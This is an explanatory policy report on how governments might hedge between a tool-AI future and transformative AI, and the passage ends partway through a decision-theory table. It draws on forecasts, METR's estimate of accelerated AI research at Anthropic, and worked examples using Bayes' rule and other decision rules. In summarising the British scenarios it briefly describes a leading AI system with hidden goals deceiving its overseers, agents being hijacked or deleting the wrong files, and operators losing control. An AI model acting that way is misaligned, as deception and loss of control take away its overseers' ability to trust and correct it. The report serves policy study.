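# National AI strategy under uncertainty: hedging between AI as a tool and transformative AI

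## The two futures and the choices open to a government

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for what artificial intelligence to build, how quickly to spread it, what to restrict and what to study. Every such plan depends on a guess about how capable AI will become, and how soon. Some economists and computer scientists expect AI to resemble electricity and the computer in being enormously useful, spreading slowly through the economy and remaining under human control. Others expect AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work within a few years, which would affect wealth and military power in ways that have few precedents. The two futures call for different plans, and a government has to spend money and pass laws before it knows which one it faces.

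The first future is a tool-AI world, in which AI remains a powerful but bounded instrument whose effects spread over decades, as those of electricity did. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a full account of this view. The word "normal" misleads some readers, because Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal and expect AI to become far more advanced than it was when they wrote. They deny that it will escape human control or transform the economy all at once.

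The second future contains transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined the term for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and described three kinds of system that would probably qualify. The first could do everything human scientists do in developing the technology behind such a change. The second could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. The third is a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to cause the change directly. Transformative AI need not have a humanlike mind, since a system that only designed experiments could qualify if it sped up science enough.

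The bar for transformative AI is high, and people tend to underestimate it. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) pointed out that when businesses talk about AI "transforming" companies, they usually mean something that falls far short of this bar.

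"Tool AI" can also refer to a policy. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, describes a "Tool AI Pathway" in which people choose to build powerful but controllable systems with limited agency. Here, a tool-AI world means an outcome, which could arrive without anyone choosing it if progress stalled or institutions absorbed the technology slowly. The policy might not lead to that outcome, because deliberately bounded systems could still be transformative under Karnofsky's definition.

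Governments face these futures under deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model of the world. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked. Some of these disagreements will be resolved in time, but probably after governments have to decide. This is the reason to consider a hedge, which is a measure that limits the loss if the future a government is mainly planning for does not arrive.

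### What 2035 would look like

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for 2030, each with an outlook to 2040, so 2035 falls between the two dates. Two of the scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Take-Off", are near opposite ends of the range. The office gave the scenarios no probabilities, left out any response by the British government, and meant them to challenge readers' thinking.

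Growth in a tool-AI world would be easy to overlook. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) bases its adoption timeline on the spread of comparable earlier technologies, and projects that AI will raise the level of American output by 1.5 per cent by 2035. In Slow Burn, if the obstacles to adoption persist, AI has an economic effect like that of information technology in the 1990s.

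Forecasts of growth in the transformative future disagree. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, forecasters and others about a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that the economists, assuming this scenario, forecast annual growth of 3.3 per cent in 2030 and 3.5 per cent in 2050, up from 2.4 per cent in 2025. An economy that grows at 3.5 per cent for ten years ends up about 16 per cent larger than one that grows at 2 per cent. That is roughly ten times the Penn Wharton gain, but rich countries have grown that fast before. In Take-Off, growth reaches the levels of the post-war boom by 2030 and could become unprecedented in the decade after. According to Sarma and colleagues, a common yardstick for transformative AI is a tenfold acceleration of growth. From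 a base of 2 per cent, the economy would then double in under four years, which is far faster than the economists forecast.

The scenarios differ as widely on employment. In Slow Burn, firms cut or stop hiring for the most junior and routine roles, and many office workers spend the day supervising several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In the economists' rapid scenario, American unemployment rises from 4 per cent at the start to 6 per cent in 2030 and is at the same level in 2050, while the share of adults in the labour force falls from 62.6 per cent to 59 per cent in 2030 and 55 per cent in 2050. In Take-Off, which is much harsher, unemployment rises above recession levels, only half of displaced workers find new work, and entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors even as the economy booms. By 2040, large-scale automation of physical work also looks increasingly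 likely.

Military power in Slow Burn resembles today's. AI is central to drone warfare and other operations, but people stay in the loop for most uses. States attack each other's networks constantly without much escalation, because defences keep up. China narrows the American lead and may overtake it. In Take-Off, the race is as tense as the Cold War. Even a small lead in capability could let one state blind another by attacking its networks, and automated decision cycles raise the chance that people lose control of a crisis. Middle powers, including Britain, lose much of their influence. The United States keeps the best systems to itself at first and shares them with close allies months later.

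The two futures differ most in catastrophic exposure, which is the chance and scale of very large harm from AI misuse, accident or loss of control that a country faces under a given policy. In Slow Burn, agents delete the wrong files and can be hijacked, and synthetic media erodes trust in elections. In Take-Off, the leading system has acquired hidden goals in training, controls critical infrastructure and deceives its overseers, and the most extreme outcome is an existential threat. A tool-AI world can also be dangerous. A third scenario, "Open Frontier", has the same slow technical progress as Slow Burn, but capable open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) are widespread. Attackers generally outpace defenders, AI automates hacking campaigns that last weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of systems completely.

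### Three events that debates run together

Much of the disagreement about AI's future comes from people forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, businesses and agencies deploy it in products and everyday work. Finally, society changes measurably, in productivity, jobs, national security or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

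Diffusion, the spread of AI into use, covers everything between the first event and the last. The term needs a qualifier each time, because spreading AI at home, selling it abroad and releasing open-weight models carry different risks. The number of users is also a poor measure of how much they use AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but so lightly that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of work hours.

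The three events require responses at different times. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen matters as soon as it exists, so Sarma and colleagues would base security policy on what models have been shown to do. They would base labour policy on observed effects on jobs, provided that systems for helping workers are already in place.

When the events in each future are considered separately, the two futures look like the ends of a range. Open Frontier and Slow Burn have the same level of AI capability but differ sharply in security. In the other two British scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can do most of what a remote worker does. Unemployment stays stable in one, but reaches recession levels in the other because firms use the same abilities to replace people. The Centre for Future Generations maps five paths, which range from a plateau in capability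 to a rapid takeoff and include corporate concentration and geopolitical rivalry. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) suggests that AI's median effects could be governable while its tail risks are of another order.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this framing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up to the essay, they say that their view and the superintelligence view rest on different accounts of how technology changes society, and that someone who mixes the two may end up with an inconsistent hodgepodge. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. This seems right about theories, but a government plans for outcomes, and those can fall between the two futures.

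The most important in-between case is fast progress in capability with slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis allows for it, since they expect gradual effects even if capabilities advance quickly. Karnofsky's definitions do too, because a system able to do most jobs meets the detailed version even if hardly anyone employs it and the revolution has not happened. In 2035, a few laboratories might run systems better than any human researcher, while hospitals, courts and ministries still use AI for drafting and search. Growth figures would look like those of a tool-AI world, so a finance ministry that watched only productivity and employment would conclude that nothing unusual was happening. Yet the laboratories would hold systems of great military value that a thief could steal and that outsiders would know little about until the owners decided to use them.

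Researchers disagree about how dangerous that world is. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI, which gives society many points at which to intervene. Sarma and colleagues think a dangerous capability can do harm before wide deployment. The disagreement is partly about what "deployment" means. A company that uses its best model to help design the next one has deployed it, but only to itself, and the usual limits on adoption (liability, regulators, wary clients) barely apply there. For the mixed case, the second view therefore looks closer to the truth, at least for theft, sabotage and AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's point still holds for effects on jobs and growth.

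### The levers

A government can choose between two broad strategies. A diffusion-first strategy prioritizes wide adoption of AI over leading its development or restricting it. A frontier-first strategy prioritizes having and securing the most capable models over wide adoption. Most real plans contain some of each and differ in which measures they fund first.

| Lever | What it includes | Slow to build? | Hard to reverse? |
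|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and energy | Chips, data centres, power supply | Yes | Yes, the money is sunk, though the capacity has other uses |
| Adoption | Public purchasing, training, support for displaced workers | Partly: retraining and benefit systems take years | Rarely at first; more so once critical services depend on AI |
| Export rules | Who may buy chips and models | Probably not | Easy to repeal, but buyers who have built their own supply may not return |
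| Model security | Protection of model parameters against theft | Probably | The protection can be relaxed; a theft is permanent |
| Safety research | Methods for controlling and understanding AI systems | Yes | No |
| Evaluation bodies | Staff, secure test facilities, access to models | Yes | No |
| Regulation | From reporting duties to licences and bans | Varies | Often |
| Diplomacy | Standards, shared limits, ways to check compliance | Probably | Varies; lost trust is slow to return |

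A government cannot quickly acquire some of the capabilities it may need. Winter and Bullock's central argument in *Radical Optionality* (2026) is that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers take years, so a state that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late. Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument about research programmes, talent and computing infrastructure, and warn that stopping and restarting them whenever forecasts change is costly.

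How quickly a government can adopt a measure does not determine how easily it can undo it. A legislature can sometimes pass a detailed rule faster than an agency can hire people to enforce it, and the rule may then outlast the reasons for it. Winter and Bullock give the example of the 1992 US law on home audio recording, which personal computers almost immediately made largely obsolete. They would delay heavy regulation and build capacity in the meantime. In *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Bullock discusses transparency, reporting, evaluations, cybersecurity standards and technical hiring as ways to build that capacity. Permissive decisions can also be irreversible, and open-weight models are the clearest case. A government that permits a release can change the law the following year, but it cannot recall the copies.

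### Two ways to be wrong

A government can prepare for a transformation that does not come. If it prepared by imposing strict rules, those rules create compliance costs that large incumbents bear more easily than start-ups, hinder open development and restrict useful defensive tools. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A government can also build too much. In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 slows growth, and a state that had staked its budget on frontier AI would share in the losses.

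A government can also fail to prepare for a transformation that does come. Dangerous capabilities then arrive without safeguards, ministers improvise, and countries with more coherent plans pull ahead. Winter and Bullock add that an unprepared state is likely to regulate late, harshly and badly, which harms industry without protecting the public. Ordinary procedure can lead to this error without anyone deciding to take the risk. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 a year.

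Many people conclude that governments should plan for an early transformation, because being unprepared for one would be far worse than preparing needlessly. Sarma and colleagues take this argument seriously but point out that, pushed to the extreme, it justifies almost any precaution, since one can always name a possible catastrophe. Winter and Bullock accept something close to that conclusion for measures that only require public money. They would spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation, even if a given measure had a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, but they refuse to extend the argument to measures that slow innovation. The harm from preparing needlessly therefore depends heavily on the measure. An evaluation body that finds little to do wastes its budget and some scarce staff time. A licensing regime for systems that never appear also leads firms to abandon projects whose value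 nobody can measure.

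## Forecasts and measurements: which future is arriving

How much a government should spend on guarding against each mistake depends partly on how likely each future is. Forecasters have long tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by asking experts, running prediction markets and extrapolating trends. In 2026 outside evaluators also measured whether AI was speeding up AI research at one leading company, and several forecasters changed their minds within days because of the result. The measurement covers only AI research at that company, though, and the wider economy has so far changed little.

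### Surveys, markets and models

The largest recent survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Grace and colleagues conducted in 2023 and published in 2025. They estimated the year by which researchers gave each milestone an even chance of arriving. The median was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", roughly the point at which machines outperform people at every task, and 2116 for "full automation of labor". A survey one year earlier produced medians of 2060 and 2164.

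A finance ministry that quotes 2047 and a labour ministry that quotes 2116 could be relying on the same survey. The 69-year gap probably reflects the wording of the questions rather than respondents' beliefs about AI. Sarma and colleagues attribute it partly to the time that deployment takes, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. The main difference is that the 2047 forecast concerns tasks and the 2116 forecast concerns occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is unclear what would keep any occupation out of their reach for seven more decades.

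Expertise in AI may not help much in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. In 2015, Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions and could not distinguish the experts' from the laypeople's. They also noticed that forecasters tend to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they make the forecast, although the dataset was small.

The median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel (2025) expected AI's effect on society to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century" by 2040, which sounds closer to a tool-AI world than to a second industrial revolution. The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 81 per cent and another quarter said 30 per cent. The newsletter *Understanding AI* reported that in November 2026 Levent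 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude.

Prediction platforms such as Metaculus combine the forecasts of many people and score them for accuracy. In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people, was about 2070. By early 2026 it was about 2033. These platforms react to news faster than annual surveys, and Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions. But a platform has to define AGI by something a referee can check, and Sarma and colleagues note that narrower targets are easier to reach, which probably makes the dates too early. In markets that use money, few people will tie it up for decades, so a rich participant can move the price.

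Compute-based models start from the processing power needed to train AI. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report (2020) estimated how much computation the human brain performs and projected when developers could afford a comparable amount for training. Its median estimate was around 2050. Analysts who put newer trends into such models get about 2030. However, estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that matching it produces general intelligence. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the resulting better AI does more of that research. Its output depends mostly on the assumed speed at which AI replaces researchers.

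Other forecasters extrapolate what models can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and reached nearly five hours in December 2025. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, built its model on this trend but has become less satisfied with it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length would let a company do without programmers, or whether the trend should steepen. They now prefer to extrapolate how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They subtract one from that multiple, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and continue the curve. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast as they did without AI,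 one doubling brings them to twice as fast and the next to three times.

### How much weight a date can bear

Sarma and colleagues rate these signals for consistency and independence, not accuracy. They give high ratings to growth in computing power, capital investment and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. They give a medium rating to the statistical laws that link computing power to performance, and low ratings to specific dates and to forecasts of growth and employment. The high rating for investment seems generous, because the companies that spend the most also publish some of the boldest forecasts, and a company may spend because it fears a rival, whatever it believes about AGI.

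The AI Futures Project has checked its own record, which few forecasters do. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and later revised the figure to about 75 per cent. By then Kokotajlo had moved the expected date of AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the group's dates moved earlier again. These are different milestones, but within about a year the dates moved later and then earlier. It is reasonable for forecasters to revise their dates this way, but a budget that changed with each revision would be very badly run.

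Forecasts also alter what they predict. Moore's law, the expectation that chips would improve at a steady rate, began as an observation. The semiconductor industry then adopted it as a road map, and companies invested to avoid falling behind it. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon can likewise attract money and talent, or it can lead governments to restrict development. The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the group uses the forecast to argue for a slowdown. If governments take that advice, the predicted event may not happen by the forecast date, and the forecast will look worse than it was.

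### Acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the pace of AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

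METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Considering all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were near 1.3 or 3 times.

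AI is not necessarily the cause of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

Before METR's work, Sarma and colleagues had reasonably questioned this kind of evidence. If research ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory might automate more of its work just to keep up its old pace. METR's measure largely avoids this problem because it tracks how good the finished models are, not how much code the staff produce. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the figure may be lower because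 Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. On this evidence, progress at Anthropic has probably accelerated. It is less certain that the pace has doubled, and the doubling may not apply to the whole industry.

Public data partly support the idea of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A new technique can raise the pace for a while without AI doing any of the research, so acceleration alone does not establish a feedback loop.

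Accelerating revenue growth is weaker evidence of an AI acceleration than it appears. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth speeds up even if neither company grows faster than before.

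### From the measurement to a forecast

Five days after METR published its estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. From METR's figures for how much progress had sped up and how much of that was due to AI, they concluded that AI's contribution alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without AI researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

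The group used several methods, and most of them point to 2027. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", a measure of how well AI chooses what to work on, gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated point to late 2027, and its engineers' reports of their speed-up point to mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its existing model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

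These routes are less independent than they look. Most of them rely on data from Anthropic, so an error in its figures, or something peculiar to the company, would shift them together. The self-reports are the weakest part. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Self-reports had also proved unreliable in METR's 2025 trial, where experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The filtered model has a different problem. In August the group's most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. When something that unlikely happens, the model is probably wrong somewhere, and keeping only the few runs that fit does not fix it. Lifland and colleagues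 looked for the error but could not reach strong conclusions.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, still expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast debate of 27 November 2026, he gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. Even so, a one-in-five chance within about two years is far above the level at which governments normally prepare for a disaster. Someone who accepts Erdil's numbers could still reject many of the measures the AI Futures Project wants, because its case for them rests on a much shorter deadline.

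### The economy so far

The measured economic effects look much more like a tool-AI world. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent. Most of the money goes on imports. Including the accompanying stock-market boom brings the gain to about 0.6 per cent. Nearly all of this comes from people spending money because they expect AI to be valuable, and such spending could happen in either future. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

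In one study, consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but much worse work on tasks outside them. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI had minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. Both studies concern AI that is now badly out of date. Firms may also need years of training and reorganisation before any gain appears in national statistics, as happened with electricity.

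Employment data offer a more recent and more ambiguous sign. In November 2026, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, who produced the figure, say employers never filled these jobs and name AI as a possible cause. That trend is an uncertain baseline, so little can be concluded from the figure alone.

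Sarma and colleagues propose five indicators, each relevant to a particular disagreement about AI. They advise governments to use these for regular assessment, not as automatic triggers. Their readings from early 2026 quickly became dated. The review places AI well below experts on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, but elsewhere gives one model a score of about 85 per cent. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review from Epoch AI, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

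| Indicator | What it helps to decide | Early 2026, from Sarma and colleagues | Latest evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel reasoning | Whether current methods are enough | Expert level on some tests, well below it on the most novel | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI |
| Automation of AI research | Whether AI will speed up its own development | Tools help programmers; people direct the research | Progress about twice as fast at Anthropic, mostly because of AI (METR) |
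| Economic use | How quickly AI changes the economy | Gains for some workers, none visible in national figures | Productivity gains still "debatable and not large" (Furman) |
| Investment in compute | Whether larger systems keep improving | Training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Data-centre building on course to be among the largest peacetime booms in American history (Furman) |
| Sensitive capabilities | How soon AI becomes a security problem | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | A clear jump in exploiting software flaws (Epoch AI) |

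The first, second and last rows have changed a great deal, while the economic row has hardly changed. This is the mixed case, in which capabilities advance quickly but diffuse slowly. A government could also see this pattern shortly before a rapid transformation, since laboratories would notice the change before anyone else.

### How far one sign should move the odds

Under Bayes' rule, seeing a sign multiplies the odds of transformative AI by the chance of seeing that sign if transformative AI is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it in a tool-AI world. A sign that is nearly certain in both futures has a ratio close to one, so it hardly changes the odds, however impressive it is.

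Suppose a minister gives transformative AI by 2035 a 30 per cent chance and a tool-AI world 70 per cent. All the numbers here are invented, and each row starts again from 30 per cent.

| Sign | Chance if transformative AI is coming | Chance in a tool-AI world | Ratio | New probability of transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model beats a difficult benchmark | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 32% |
| National figures show no clear productivity gain in 2026 | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 27% |
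| AI doubles the pace of research at a leading laboratory | 50% | 10% | 5 | 68% |
| An evaluator with partial data reports such a doubling | 55% | 27% | 2.04 | 47% |

The first two signs get most of the attention in public debate, but neither changes the minister's probability by more than about three percentage points. If the minister treated ten benchmark results as independent signs, the probability would rise to 57 per cent. But if the same new training method produced all ten, they should count as little more than one sign.

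The last row assumes that the evaluator sometimes errs, reporting a doubling 90% of the time when one has occurred and 20% of the time when none has. Those false alarms cut the update by more than half. Better access to the laboratory's data would make them rarer, so the same report would be stronger evidence of a doubling.

Most of the disagreement concerns the third row. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view might say that AI could easily double the pace of software research in a world where everything else changes slowly, and put the chance of that at 40 per cent instead of 10. The ratio then falls to 1.25 and the new probability to 35 per cent. The two sides can accept METR's figure and still disagree about what it implies. To make progress, each side would have to say in advance what it expects to see.

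### What laboratories do not publish

Governments have to make these estimates with part of the evidence missing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to omit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. This may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

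Unreleased models are also evidence of how fast AI is advancing. According to Mowshowitz, including internal models makes it much harder to argue that Anthropic made one jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. A government that tests only released models may therefore miss an acceleration while it is happening.

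Company summaries do not fill the gap. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The numbers barely differ, but "not yet" is more reassuring than "about two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

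Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that governments may be unprepared for sudden advances because the people who understand the models work mainly at the frontier laboratories. Sarma and colleagues suggest that laboratories record the automation of their research in a standard form, which they could share with regulators or a trusted consortium. No laboratory has much reason to go first, since it would expose itself to competitors and regulators while the others disclosed nothing. METR's investigation shows that a company will sometimes open its records voluntarily, but the investigation covers one company over eleven weeks, and other laboratories could be moving faster or slower.

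### Which tool-AI worlds remain possible

Evidence from 2026 has weakened two versions of the tool-AI world. In the first, current methods cannot solve problems unlike those in their training data. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, has argued that language models lack the understanding of the world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence needs. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against broad forms of this claim, but weaker evidence against the part about the physical world, because a computer can check a proof more easily than a plan for running a factory. In the second version, AI keeps improving at its old pace while contributing little to its own development. METR's findings are hard to reconcile with this, at least at Anthropic.

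Slow diffusion at home remains possible. Furman's figures are consistent with it, and regulation, liability and the need to reorganise work still hold firms back. Those who expect rapid change reply that sufficiently capable AI would help firms overcome these obstacles by adapting to each workplace and learning on the job. Nobody has been able to test this claim, and today's productivity figures do not refute it, because it concerns systems more capable than those in use.

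Bottlenecks outside software could also keep AI's effects gradual. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models research as a search through hypotheses, a share *r* of which are productive. The researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability *β*, which represents intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. The chance of a productive choice at each step is therefore *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. When productive hypotheses are very rare, a smarter researcher's speed advantage over another approaches the ratio of their *β* values. In this model, a researcher with *β* = 1 can be at most ten times as fast as one with *β* = 0.1, however hard the problem.

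Testing a hypothesis takes time no matter who chooses it. In Luuk's simulations, each physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one, and even the perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Compulsory authorisation slowed capable agents further, reducing a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold in the digital setting.

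The result depends on Luuk's assumption that the length of a test is fixed, however intelligent the AI. A real AI might design quicker experiments, replace some with simulation or run thousands at once. The argument still seems sound for drugs, factories and power stations, where trials and construction take years. It is much weaker for AI research and hacking, which are largely digital. A world with this bottleneck could therefore have both slow growth and severe cyberattacks.

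The last possibility is that progress stalls later. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would run out of good public text written by people between 2026 and 2032, and synthetic data may or may not replace it. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and in the research workforce to slow, not counting any help from AI. Investors could lose patience, especially if productivity gains stay small. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, and a year is a short time in a national strategy. Some researchers expect limits in hardware, data or ideas to put a decade or more between AI that can automate its own research and AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything.

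If AI progress stalled in 2028, governments would still have far more capable AI than they had in 2025. Firms would spend decades learning to use it, much as they did with electricity, and its cyber capabilities would already exist.

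## Decision theory: choosing when probabilities are disputed

Two ministers who read the same evidence might put the chance of transformative AI by 2035 at 15 per cent and 60 per cent. Neither can prove the other wrong, but the government must still set a budget. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers several rules for this situation, only some of which require probabilities. Different rules can lead to different policies on the same facts.

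### Three rules and one table

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe what the decision rules share. A decision-maker lists the available policies and the possible futures, then scores each policy's outcome in each future. Almost everyone agrees that the first step is to discard any policy if another does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. People disagree about how to choose among the rest.

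The table below compares three such policies using invented scores, each of which combines growth, security and catastrophic exposure. "Plateau" means a world where AI remains a tool. Under hedged diffusion, a government spreads AI widely at home but also pays for safeguards and restricts the riskiest uses.

| Policy | Plateau | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-first | 100 | −100 |
| Slow adoption | 40 | 30 |
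| Hedged diffusion | 85 | 20 |

Under the expected-value rule, the government multiplies each policy's score in each future by the probability of that future, adds the results and picks the policy with the highest total. If *p* is the probability of transformation, diffusion-first is worth 100 − 200*p*, slow adoption 40 − 10*p* and hedged diffusion 85 − 65*p*. At *p* = 0.3 the totals are 40, 37 and 65.5, so hedged diffusion wins. Diffusion-first is best when *p* is below about 0.11, hedged diffusion between there and about 0.82, and slow adoption above that.

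Maximin needs no probabilities. The government picks the policy whose worst possible score is highest. Here the worst scores are −100 for diffusion-first, 30 for slow adoption and 20 for hedged diffusion, so the government chooses slow adoption. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this rule in a 1950 book. The rule can be very pessimistic. Compared with hedged diffusion, slow adoption gives up 45 points in a plateau to gain 10 in a transformation, and the government would choose it even if it thought the chance of a transformation was one in a thousand.

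Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, objected to this pessimism and suggested looking at regret, the gap between a choice's result in a given future and the best result possible in that future. In a plateau, the best policy scores 100 and slow adoption scores 40, so slow adoption has a regret of 60. Under minimax regret, the government picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

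| Policy | Worst score | Regret in a plateau | Regret in a transformation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-first | −100 | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| Slow adoption | 30 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
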